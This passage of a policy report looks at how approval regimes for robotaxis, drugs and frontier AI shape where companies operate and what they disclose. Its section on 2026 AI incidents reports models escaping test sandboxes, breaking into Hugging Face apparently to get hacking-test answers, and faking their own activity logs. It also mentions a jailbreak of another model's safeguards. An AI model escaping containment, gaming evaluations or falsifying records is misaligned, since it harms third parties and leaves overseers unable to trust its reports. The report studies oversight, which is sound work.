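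Companies that want to run robotaxis also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. The DMV, which suspended the robotaxi company Cruise's permits in 2023, now has milder options. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists limits on a fleet's size, speed and operating area, and on the weather it can drive in.

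Until this year, California banned self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Kodiak, which develops such trucks, kept its headquarters in Mountain View but ran them mainly in Texas. The ban applied to where the trucks were tested, so Kodiak avoided it without moving its research. Texas would have attracted some of the testing anyway because it has long, busy freight routes. Kodiak has welcomed California's new rules for their clarity, but how much testing it moves back to the state will be better evidence of their effect than its statement.

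Texas has become stricter. Under Senate Bill 2807, every company operating automated vehicles commercially has needed state authorisation since 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. Fox 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* lists conditions including insurance, a recording device, and the ability to reach a safe state if the system fails. Texas sets no minimum test mileage, so its permit is still much easier to get than California's.

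Waymo was already operating in Dallas, Houston, Austin and San Antonio when Texas's requirement took effect, and people in Austin had made dozens of complaints about its cars. Having to file an application is unlikely to make it leave those cities. A state can attract companies with light rules and tighten them once the companies have customers and depots there, much as Kydland and Prescott would predict. A company choosing a location should therefore consider how stable the rules are as well as how strict they are now.

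### Federal exemptions for unusual cars

Federal safety standards apply in every state, so a company whose car doesn't meet them can't avoid the problem by moving. Many of these standards were written for cars with human drivers, and a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). General Motors asked for one in February 2022 for the Cruise Origin, a robotaxi without manual controls. It still had no decision when it cancelled the vehicle in July 2024.

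In a June 2025 NHTSA announcement, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy conceded that the agency's exemption process had been "rightly criticized for taking years". The agency promised to shorten its initial reviews and do more of its oversight after granting an exemption. In a letter about the changes, NHTSA (2025) said it expected to decide most requests "within months rather than years".

That is a forecast, and NHTSA faces no penalty if it is wrong. Sidley's *Department of Transportation Announces a Streamlined Regulatory Exemption Process for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that the agency hadn't changed the regulation itself. The law still requires NHTSA to publish a notice of each application and invite public comments, as a 2026 Federal Register notice explains. This year NHTSA also published more detailed instructions for applicants, *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced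 Application Instructions*, and is still taking comments on them.

Waymo avoided the wait by fitting its equipment to ordinary cars that kept their steering wheels. The federal rule changed the design of Waymo's product rather than where the company operated, and a capability threshold might affect an AI developer in the same way.

NHTSA is also revising the standards themselves and says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes. Companies would then rely on a general rule instead of separate decisions. That would help a company planning a new factory more than a faster exemption would, because exemptions last only two or three years.

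### The American drug lag

Drug approval rules apply to the product, wherever its maker is based. A Swiss company needs the FDA's permission to sell a drug in the United States, just as an American one does. After Congress tightened the rules in 1962, companies couldn't avoid them by moving, but they could sell in other countries first.

In 1973 the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs that became available in Britain and the United States over the previous decade. Nearly four times as many drugs were available only in Britain as were available only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries at different times, Britain got about twice as many first. People called the difference the "drug lag". For most of that decade Britain relied on a voluntary committee to review new drugs, an arrangement that resembles the US framework for frontier models.

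Some delays protected Americans, so a count of late drugs includes harmful ones as well as useful ones. Practolol, a heart drug, went on sale in Britain in 1970, but the FDA never approved it. It damaged some patients' eyes so badly that its maker withdrew it from general use.

The rules also affected where companies made drugs. Until 1986, US law generally prohibited the export of drugs that the FDA hadn't approved. An American company that wanted to sell a new drug in Britain while the FDA reviewed it therefore had to make the drug abroad. Congress had wanted to protect patients, but slow approval and the export ban together gave companies a reason to build factories overseas.

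The lag later reversed. Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported in 2012 that about 64% of the new drugs approved in both the United States and the EU in the previous decade had reached the American market first. The FDA took a median of 303 days to complete its first review, compared with 366 for the European Medicines Agency. The fees and deadlines of 1992 probably contributed. But Americans also pay much higher prices for new drugs than Europeans, which gives companies a good reason to apply in the United States first.

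### China's switch to approval by default

Until 27 July 2018, companies in China needed explicit approval before testing a new drug on people. From that date, they could begin if the regulator raised no objection within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. *Balancing medical innovation and affordability in the new healthcare ecosystem in China* lists slow trial applications among the main reasons new drugs had reached Chinese patients late.

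The number of trials rose from 918 in 2014 to 2,756 in 2019, according to *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China*. That is growth of about 25% a year, but most of the period came before the new default, so the change probably doesn't explain all of it. *Trends of Phase I Clinical Trials of New Drugs in Mainland China* found that early-stage trials grew by an average of 37% a year from 2011 to 2020, helped by national programmes to support new drugs.

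China had also begun a much broader reform in 2015, when 22,000 applications were waiting. The regulator hired more reviewers, talked more with applicants, and required only a notification for some studies that compare generic drugs with the originals. *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021* reports that these and other measures had eliminated the backlog by the end of 2017, months before approval by default began. This change may have made waiting times more predictable, but the annual totals can't show how many trials it added.

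Default approval of drug trials in China didn't mean automatic approval. In 2020 companies made 1,099 applications to test new drugs, and the regulator approved 879 of them, or 80%, according to *Quantitative evaluation and obstacle factor diagnosis of drug regulatory capacity in China*. The next year it approved 81% of 1,830 applications. The regulator evidently had enough staff to object within the time allowed. If it had still had its old backlog, the same default might have let through many trials that nobody had examined.

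The extra trials in China didn't necessarily come at other countries' expense, since Chinese companies were developing many more drugs of their own. A company that tests in China also still has to satisfy the regulator wherever it sells. In 2022 the US FDA declined to approve the cancer drug sintilimab for lung cancer because its main trial had taken place only in China.

### AI products withheld from Europe

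Frontier developers have delayed or withheld some releases in Europe, as Swiss and American drug companies once did in the United States. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

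GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The usual obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model, though the data ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

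The companies' explanations have varied. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta blamed a delay to its Llama models on compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, after Irish regulators questioned its use of Facebook and Instagram posts for training. Euronews (2025) reported that Apple had withheld live translation through its earphones, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, as the reason. According to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers suspected companies of slowing their launches to make a political point.

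GovAI relied on public sources to assign causes, so a company that blamed regulation for a commercial decision could have misled it. A comparison of the EU with the UK is harder to dismiss, because Britain kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU. Meta withheld or delayed about 26% of its releases in the EU but 15% in the UK. In 2024, it planned to release a version of Llama that could handle images, but only in Britain and not in the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* reports that Meta cited the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation.

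In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal blames the way the EU applies the GDPR rather than the law itself. National authorities interpreted the law in contradictory ways, whereas Britain quickly decided that Meta could train on its users' data. GovAI also points to slower clarification in the EU, but adds that enforcement is more aggressive there. A company may therefore hold back a model because it doesn't know the rule or because it knows the rule and expects a fine.

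A rough calculation shows why a company might wait even when it thinks a launch is probably lawful. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day in profit, a fifth of it in the EU, and the company's annual revenue is $20 billion. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide revenue, or $800 million here. If regulators need 71 days to clarify the law, waiting costs

71 × $2 million = $142 million.

Launching immediately is worth the risk only if the chance of the maximum fine is below 142/800, or about 18%. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so a real company could tolerate a higher chance of some fine. A clear answer on the first day would make the wait unnecessary, and even a refusal would let the company start changing the product.

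Claude 3 Opus, the highest-performing model for part of 2024, reached Anthropic's web app in the EU after a 71-day delay. European software developers got access through Anthropic's API on the same day as Americans, so much of the economic value may have arrived on time. GovAI counts this delay as one entry, the same as a model that never arrived.

Delays became less common over time. GovAI suggests this was because regulators had clarified the law and companies had built better compliance teams. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Europe. Study co-author John Lidiard still urged policymakers to treat delayed access as a drawback when they design AI rules (quoted in Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

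### China's filing system for generative AI

China regulates the launch of AI services more directly. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the service could influence public opinion. Officials call this a filing, but it works much like approval because they test the product and a company can't launch until they accept the filing.

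The technical standard for the assessment is unusually specific. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. These thresholds help developers prepare, although officials still have much discretion over what counts as acceptable. Much of the standard concerns political content rather than catastrophic risk. The 2023 measures set no deadline for the security assessment.

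The system affected launches but didn't stop them. Baidu introduced its chatbot Ernie by invitation in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August, about two weeks after the rules took effect. By the end of 2024 the authorities had accepted 302 services.

China's rules exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train and test a model before filing, or serve only foreign customers. An American company that wants Chinese users is subject to the rules even if it stays in California. The filing system gives developers little reason to move their research, and Chinese companies have continued to build leading models at home.

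### What moved after the reviews of 2026

The US reviews of June 2026 changed who got models first. Officials approved GPT-5.6's first users one by one (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). They also let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again before foreign ones. GovAI now thinks US national security concerns may be a greater barrier to European access than Europe's own regulation.

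Other governments responded quickly, at least in words. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, describes renewed interest in countries controlling their own AI. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warned that frequent blocks would leave British companies that build on American models a step behind. If such fears lead customers to choose other suppliers, American developers could lose business because of discretionary review, even if none of them moves an office.

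There is no good evidence that the reviews caused a frontier developer to relocate its research. The British government tried to attract Anthropic with proposals ranging from a bigger office to a second stock listing in London, but Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department prompted that effort. Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026) dates it to April, two months before the export controls.

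A larger London office wouldn't have helped Anthropic in June, because the directive also covered its foreign employees, wherever they worked. Such controls make it riskier for an American developer to put research staff abroad. They may also give a founder who hasn't yet chosen a country a reason to start outside the United States, just as the old ban on drug exports gave drug makers a reason to build factories abroad.

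The holds also lasted less than three weeks, which is too short a time to relocate a laboratory. If repeated reviews made launches unpredictable for years, the effect might appear first in where companies hired or signed leases.

### Threats to leave

Companies often warn that a proposed rule will drive them out. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and that September the company announced an office in Dublin. Opponents of California's SB 1047 gave similar warnings in 2024. California has since enacted the milder SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco. Neither case proves that the warnings were false, because the EU softened its draft after lobbying and SB 1047 never became law.

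Moving a frontier laboratory would be difficult for reasons unrelated to regulation. Many of the people who know how to train these models live around San Francisco, where they can change employers without moving. Training also requires enough electricity for a city and tens of thousands of advanced chips, which the US government restricts companies from sending to some countries. A company would need to find all of this in the new location before it could benefit from lighter rules.

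Data centres' need for land, electricity and grid connections can also make regulation seem to influence where developers build more than it does. OpenAI's researchers are mainly in California, while one of its largest data centres is in Abilene, Texas. Texas has more land, cheaper electricity and faster grid connections. California's AI law SB 53 wouldn't explain the choice, because a developer has the same duties under it wherever its computers are.

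Threats to delay a launch are easier to believe than threats to relocate, because a company can hold back a product in one country without moving anyone and can reverse the decision later. Meta delayed or withheld about a quarter of its model releases in the EU.

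## Effects on honest disclosure

A developer that submits a model for review still chooses how much to tell the reviewers. It knows things about the model that they may not discover in 30 days, some of which could stop the launch. Lying to federal officials is a crime, but a company can leave out a great deal without lying. But economists have an argument that a company would reveal even bad news to an authority that can stop it, because officials will assume something worse if it keeps quiet.

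### What officials can infer from silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. The seller may stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose every model has a danger score between 0 and 100, all scores are equally likely, and an authority delays each model by one day for every point it expects the model to score. If no developer reveals its score, the authority expects 50 and delays every model by 50 days. Developers with scores below 50 will then prove them to shorten their delays, so a developer with a score of 20 will wait only 20 days. The authority now knows that the remaining developers score between 50 and 100, so it expects 75, and those below 75 reveal their scores too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 100 has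 nothing to gain by revealing it.

Full disclosure depends on the authority knowing that the developer has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when the authority isn't sure. Suppose models' risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the authority delays a model by one day for each point it expects the model to score. There is a 75% chance that a developer has tested its model, and a developer that hasn't tested can't prove it. Developers that have tested and found a score above 67 will then stay silent. They make up a third of the 75%, so there are as many of them as untested developers. Their models average 83 and the untested ones average 50, so the authority's best guess about a silent developer is about 67. A developer with a score of 90 therefore saves 23 days by staying silent.

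If p is the chance that a developer has tested, developers stay silent above a score of

100 × (1 − √(1 − p)) / p.

At p = 99%, the cut-off is 91 and only the most dangerous 9% of tested models stay hidden. At p = 50%, the cut-off is 59 and the most dangerous 41% stay hidden. An authority therefore gains a lot from knowing which tests a company has run, even before it sees the results.

A company can also avoid having bad news to disclose by not looking for it. Steven Shavell pointed out in 1994 that a duty to disclose weakens the incentive to investigate, because the company can no longer keep a bad result to itself. He was writing about sales, where what a seller learns can earn it a better price. Testing a frontier model mainly benefits people outside the company who are spared an attack, and they don't pay the developer for it.

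### How the regime changes the incentive

Suppose a launch is worth 100 to a developer. An optional test costs 2 and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw, which the developer would have to report and could fix for 10. If nobody looks for the flaw, it will eventually cost the developer 30 in lawsuits and lost customers.

| | Expected value to the developer |
|---|---|
| No test | 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 94 |
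| Test, when published criteria guarantee approval after the fix | 100 − 2 − 0.2 × 10 = 96 |
| Test, when officials might still refuse after the fix (30% chance) | 100 − 2 − 0.2 × (10 + 30) = 90 |

The flaw and the fix are the same in both cases, but the developer runs the test under published criteria and skips it under case-by-case approval. It skips the test if it thinks the chance of refusal after a fix is above 10%.

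Published criteria also have a drawback. A company knows which facts would block deployment, so it can talk freely about everything else but has a strong reason not to look for those facts. The authority can partly address this by making the relevant tests compulsory. Under open discretion, any fact might block deployment, so a company's lawyers will want to check every sentence that goes to the government. But an official with discretion can be lenient with a company because it came forward, which is harder under a fixed pass mark. The company has to believe that the official's successor will also be lenient, so the commitment problem returns.

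Deadlines affect when companies disclose problems. If release becomes lawful on day 30 of a review, a developer that finds a flaw on day 25 gains by waiting a week to report it. If release stays barred until officials decide, officials can hold off deciding until they get answers. Even then, a company has reason to withhold late findings if reporting them would prolong the review, as major new data can add three months to a drug review.

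### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met city, state and federal officials the next day. GM and Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 people and read more than 200,000 documents to review what happened. According to Cruise's summary of the review, the company played, or tried to play, a 45-second video in the meetings that included the dragging. Bad internet connections interrupted the video in some meetings. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud because the company preferred to let the "video speak for itself". Cruise showed journalists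 a shorter video, and its first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

Many people at Cruise could have spoken up. Gizmodo reports that more than 100 employees knew about the accident before the meetings with officials. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some of them knew about the dragging but didn't tell the colleagues briefing officials, and those colleagues found out while watching the video with the officials.

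California's DMV gave a different account. Luu, a software engineer who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, records the DMV's claim that the video it saw showed only part of the accident. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars indefinitely, saying that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that the cars were not safe for the public.

Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and co-founder Daniel Kan resigned in November, and in December the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its workforce, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reported.

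Quinn Emanuel did not find enough evidence to show that Cruise had meant to deceive anyone. It blamed poor leadership, an "us versus them" attitude toward officials and a misunderstanding of what regulators needed to know. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report described Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not cover GM's.

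The fines came later and were small. The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500 in June 2024, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million that September. In November, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, whereas GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business.

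The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. But GM cited growing competition and the cost of expansion as its reasons for closing the business, so Cruise's silence can't fully explain the closure. The DMV had also judged the cars unsafe, and it might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described the dragging at the start of the first meeting. Another company could conclude that it should always disclose damaging facts to the regulator, or that one such fact is enough to lose a permit.

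In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they behaved after a crash, so the fault was fixable within weeks. If a published schedule had set a short suspension for a fixable fault and a long one for an omission, Cruise's staff would have had an obvious reason to mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Counting disengagements

A published measure can distort what companies report even when no one hides an accident. For about a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their "disengagements" every year, meaning occasions when the technology failed or when safety required the human driver to take over. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement, though the DMV had never set a pass mark.

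Companies had to decide which takeovers counted. Apple's 2018 figures came to one disengagement every 1.1 miles, among the worst rates in the state. Apple explained to the DMV that it had originally counted almost everything, but since July had counted only "important" disengagements, such as those that might have led to a crash or a traffic violation. By that count it had 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The cars may have improved over the year, but most of the roughly 1,800-fold difference must come from the change in definition.

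Companies could also raise their score by driving on easier roads or by telling safety drivers to intervene later, which made testing more dangerous. In 2020 Vogt, then Cruise's president and chief technology officer, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Waymo made a similar criticism, although both companies ranked near the top.

If an AI authority published a limit on, say, the number of jailbreaks a developer finds per thousand hours of testing, developers could meet it by testing less skilfully. They would be more forthcoming if finding more problems didn't count against them.

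### What drug companies told the FDA and the public

Because the FDA receives the plan for each American drug trial before it starts, a company can't later pretend it never ran the trial. Doctors had no list of the trials run on older drugs and depended mostly on what appeared in journals.

In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the published articles.

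| FDA's judgement of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the trials, 94% of them apparently positive. The FDA considered only 51% of the full set positive. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell how far companies, researchers or journal editors were responsible, since editors also prefer positive results.

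Companies are also selective in what they disclose about refusals. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 refusal letters, which the agency calls complete response letters, with the companies' press releases. The letters dated from August 2008 to June 2013 and contained 687 criticisms. The press releases mentioned 93 of these, or 14%, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The share was about the same for criticisms of safety (15%) and effectiveness (16%).

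BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reports that companies issued no press release for 18% of the FDA's rejection letters. For another 21%, the press release matched nothing in the letter. Companies were more forthcoming when the FDA wanted a new clinical trial, which investors would eventually notice, but only 59% disclosed it, according to PharmaTimes' *Drugmakers omit detail on FDA drug rejections, study finds* (2015). Seven letters mentioned higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the corresponding press releases did.

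The FDA also sends "refuse-to-file" letters when an application is too poor to review. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

Investors and patients should have assumed the worst about silent companies, but many couldn't tell that the companies had anything to disclose. *The many problems of the research enterprise* (Doshi, 2015) pointed out that no company in Lurie's study released the letter itself. For years the FDA also kept the letters confidential.

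In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 refusal letters for drugs that it had later approved. In September it added 89 more, including letters about drugs still unapproved, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. Companies can now expect readers to compare their press releases with the letters. Publication won't necessarily make companies more open with the FDA itself, and a company that knows a letter will become public may argue harder over its wording.

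These studies all concern what companies told the public. They support the idea that companies disclose more when the recipient already knows which tests took place, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of approval itself. No US authority has a comparable list of the tests that frontier developers run.

### AI incidents in 2026

California's SB 53 was meant to produce such information. Before it took effect, only three of 13 AI companies that a Stanford group studied regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025). A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, described the law's approach as letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report's list of remaining tasks includes getting the government enough information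 about serious incidents.

The law's first big test came in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that linked their test environment to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the hacking test. Mission Local reports that about 700 AI agents joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

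Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

State officials concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. OpenAI could tell from the law's clear criteria what it could lawfully leave unreported, but the legislature had defined reportable incidents too narrowly.

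OpenAI did disclose some incidents voluntarily. The day before it admitted the Hugging Face attack, it announced that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that when a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system, the model went further than asked and reached the wider internet. As of late July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed such failures, though Meta did so later.

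OpenAI's report of 26 August admitted that the company had missed warning signs weeks before the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes. Mission Local dates the first irregular activity that OpenAI detected to May. Government officials examined GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, from late May until its release on 9 July, so their review overlapped with the warning signs. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI told them about the signs. OpenAI may not have looked closely enough to understand what it was seeing, in which case it had nothing to disclose.

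In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) puts the number OpenAI had made public at 27, about a third. The two numbers may not count the same kinds of event, and no court has yet tested the allegations. But the higher figure emerged only after the state had opened an investigation and, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, subpoenaed the company.

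### Whether the export controls changed what companies shared

The June export controls could have discouraged developers from disclosing flaws in their models. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, officials heard about it, and Anthropic lost two products within days. A developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model might reasonably keep it quiet.

In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior official told Fox Business the controls resulted from Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. If so, the lesson for companies would be to cooperate quickly. But the directive did not include this reason, and a company can't easily tell beforehand what officials will consider reckless.

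Developers publicly disclosed more after June than before. Within weeks of the controls ending, OpenAI admitted that its newly released GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in a cyberattack, and the government doesn't appear to have restricted the model. But Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the police, and OpenAI could expect investigators to trace it. The number of incidents was probably also rising as models became better at hacking.

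Private disclosures matter more for a review than public ones, but outsiders can't see them. The clearest effect of the controls is Anthropic's promise to warn officials promptly of significant jailbreaks. The government could show whether this made a difference by publishing how many warnings it received from each developer before and after June.

### Fines for omission and protection for reporting

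SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is too small by itself to deter developers from hiding flaws. In the earlier example of a model that earns $10 million a day, a 13-day hold like the one on GPT-5.6 would cost $130 million. A developer thinking only of money would hide a flaw to avoid that delay even if it was certain to be caught and fined. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself has asked the state to strengthen the law.

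If a company is fined for omitting what it knows but not for what it never learned, larger fines give it more reason to avoid learning. Fines for omission therefore work better when companies are also required to run particular tests.

American aviation rewards people for reporting safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year for that reason. It removes the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. The scheme has collected more than two million reports. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names aviation and nuclear power as fields that AI developers could learn from.

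The scheme would be hard to copy for AI. Anonymity works when there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but officials could guess which of half a dozen frontier developers had sent a report. The authorities can also waive the personal penalty that a pilot mainly fears without endangering anyone. But a developer mainly fears a delay to its model, and officials can't promise to ignore a dangerous flaw just because the developer reported it. They could promise not to add a fine, and to let the launch go ahead once the developer has fixed the flaw.

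SB 53 already offers a weaker protection. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law, as the law firm Sidley notes. A company can report to the state without telling its customers, but the exemption also stops outside researchers from learning from the reports.

### Employees and outside evaluators

A company's employees often know what it has left out of its disclosures, as they did at Cruise. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group it covers. The protection now applies mainly to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A similar rule at Cruise might not have covered an engineer who had seen the video but didn't work on safety.

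Outside evaluators don't risk their careers in the same way. Brundage and many co-authors (2026) propose that independent auditors use non-public information to check developers' safety claims. Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Anthropic has gone further and begun working with evaluators who have the same kind of access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require other developers to do the same.

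Honest disclosure depends heavily on who decides what evaluators may examine. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Their report describes the agents' actions in detail but contains very little about what the company knew.

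Evaluators also need records. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that the three state laws require developers to report certain incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. This gap matters more for AI than for cars because an AI system can falsify its own records, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their logs.

Evaluators with broad access would weaken the excuse for silence in Dye's model. If they raised the authority's confidence that it knew which tests a developer had run from 75% to 99%, the share of tested models whose developers stayed silent would fall from a third to about a tenth. The evaluators would have to be free to tell the authority what they saw, and a developer that pays them and can end their contract has some influence over that.

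## Favouritism, bargaining and reversals

An official who can approve or refuse a model for any reason can treat rival developers differently, ask for something in return for approval, or withdraw an approval. Many officials would never do any of this, but developers have to plan for the possibility. If nobody writes down the reasons for a decision, developers may be unable to prove afterwards what happened.

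### Ligado's two approvals

The commitment problem is worst for a company that has already spent money it can't recover, because it has to accept new terms or lose what it has spent. Economists call this "hold-up", and the satellite company Ligado was exposed to it for more than a decade.

Ligado, then called LightSquared, held frequencies next to those GPS uses and wanted to add a ground-based mobile network. In January 2011 the FCC gave it permission on the condition that it not start commercial service until the FCC was satisfied that the network wouldn't interfere with GPS. The FCC arranged tests but set no pass mark. The tests went badly, and in February 2012 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which manages the federal government's spectrum, reported that there was no practical way to prevent the interference. The FCC promptly said it would not let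 the network start and moved to cancel the permission. LightSquared filed for bankruptcy that May.

LightSquared emerged from bankruptcy in December 2015, renamed itself Ligado and proposed a network with much weaker signals. In April 2020 all five FCC commissioners approved it. The Defense Department objected, and the NTIA asked the FCC to reconsider. The agencies disagreed partly about what to measure. The Defense Department wanted to rule out any signal that raised the noise in a GPS receiver by one decibel, or about 26%, while the FCC wanted to judge whether the receiver still worked properly. In 2022 a committee of the National Academies found that most ordinary receivers would still work properly but some high-precision ones would not.

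Ligado still had no network when it sued the government in October 2023 for about $39 billion. It alleged that the Defense and Commerce departments had in effect taken its spectrum, partly by running undisclosed military systems on it. A judge let the core of the case proceed in November 2024, and Ligado filed for bankruptcy again less than two months later.

The 2012 reversal is fairly easy to defend because LightSquared had accepted the condition and the tests had found a real problem. A regulator that could never act on such results would have to be far more cautious about approving anything. After 2020, by contrast, the FCC left its approval in place, but that approval didn't bind the rest of the government.

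Frontier developers face the same difficulty. Government testers examined Fable 5 before its launch, but the Commerce Department imposed export controls three days after the launch. CEPA objects that the government disabled a model it had already cleared, within 24 hours of a complaint from another company. "Cleared" is too strong, because the testers had no power to approve models, but Anthropic could reasonably have taken their work as a sign that officials were content.

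### EchoStar's deadlines

Fixed dates don't protect a company if officials can reopen them. EchoStar, a satellite television company, was building a fourth national mobile network under licences that required it to cover certain shares of the population by certain dates. In September 2024 the FCC gave it more time in return for faster progress in some places. In May 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC opened an inquiry into whether EchoStar had met its obligations and invited comments on the extension.

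EchoStar skipped an interest payment of about $326 million and blamed the uncertainty. It agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion in August and others to SpaceX for about $17 billion in September. The FCC then ended its inquiry.

SpaceX had been telling the FCC that EchoStar barely used some of this spectrum, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had worked for President Trump until that spring. This made people suspicious, but there is no public evidence that Carr acted on SpaceX's behalf. The FCC has good reasons to want companies to use their spectrum, and the more expensive of the two sales was to AT&T. EchoStar's shareholders gained from the sales. The main loss was the fourth network, which the government had encouraged since 2019 to preserve competition.

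### A share of chip sales
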